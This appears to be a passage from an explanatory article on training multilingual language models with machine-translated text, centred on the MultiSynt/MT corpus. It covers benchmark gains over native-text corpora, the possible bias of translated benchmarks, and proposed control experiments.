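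With the total text fixed at 5 million tokens, adding translations to each example kept improving translation up to 40 languages per example, but reasoning and comprehension peaked at about six to ten. Shen and colleagues suggest that beyond that point each language gets too little text.

The translations were also turned into different kinds of instructions. Training on translation raised Llama's score on the knowledge test in low-resource languages from 42.0% to 45.3%. Training it to rate how similar sentences in different languages are, the task most directly about equivalence, lowered the score from 42.0% to 40.0%.

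### Trillions of translated tokens

The largest of these corpora, *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), contains about 4.8 trillion tokens, produced by machine-translating about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. It is the largest open pretraining corpus for many smaller European languages. Its Maltese part has 182 times as many tokens as the largest comparable collection of native text.

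One experiment compared models with 2.15 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or HPLT 2.0, a native web corpus. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed only about 28 billion tokens to match the final benchmark score of the native-text models. At 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher in relative terms.

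This gain probably doesn't come from the translations having the same meaning as the English originals, because the models trained on the translated documents as ordinary text, without the originals beside them. The gain also didn't depend much on the translation system. In Swedish, where the researchers could compare all three systems, the benchmark curves were indistinguishable, although human raters had judged one system's translations far better than another's. This suggests that benchmark scores depend on the content of the English pages, which quality filters had selected.

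The benchmarks may favor translated text, since many of them are translations from English. In an embedding space, their questions usually had more translated than native documents among their nearest neighbors. On tests originally written in Norwegian, models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two common-sense and science tests that originated in English.

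Human readers also preferred the native-text models' writing in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, but they preferred the translated-text models' writing in Bokmål, one of Norway's two written standards. The comparison rests on 482 judgments, half of them in Swedish, and Idahl and colleagues treat it as preliminary.

They acknowledge that the improvement may come entirely from better source text, and leave separating the two causes to future work. An experiment could compare the translations with native text that has passed equally strict filters, although those filters would leave little native text in smaller languages.

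Another control would test whether having the same content in both languages matters. Two bilingual models could train on the same Swedish translations and on equal amounts of English from the same high-quality source. One model would get the English originals of the Swedish documents, and the other would get different English documents of the same quality. When Gaber and colleagues made this comparison with two copies of English, identical documents did not help the model share facts. Researchers could now run the test on natural languages because MultiSynt/MT links each translation to its source. The result might differ there because natural languages have tokens in common.
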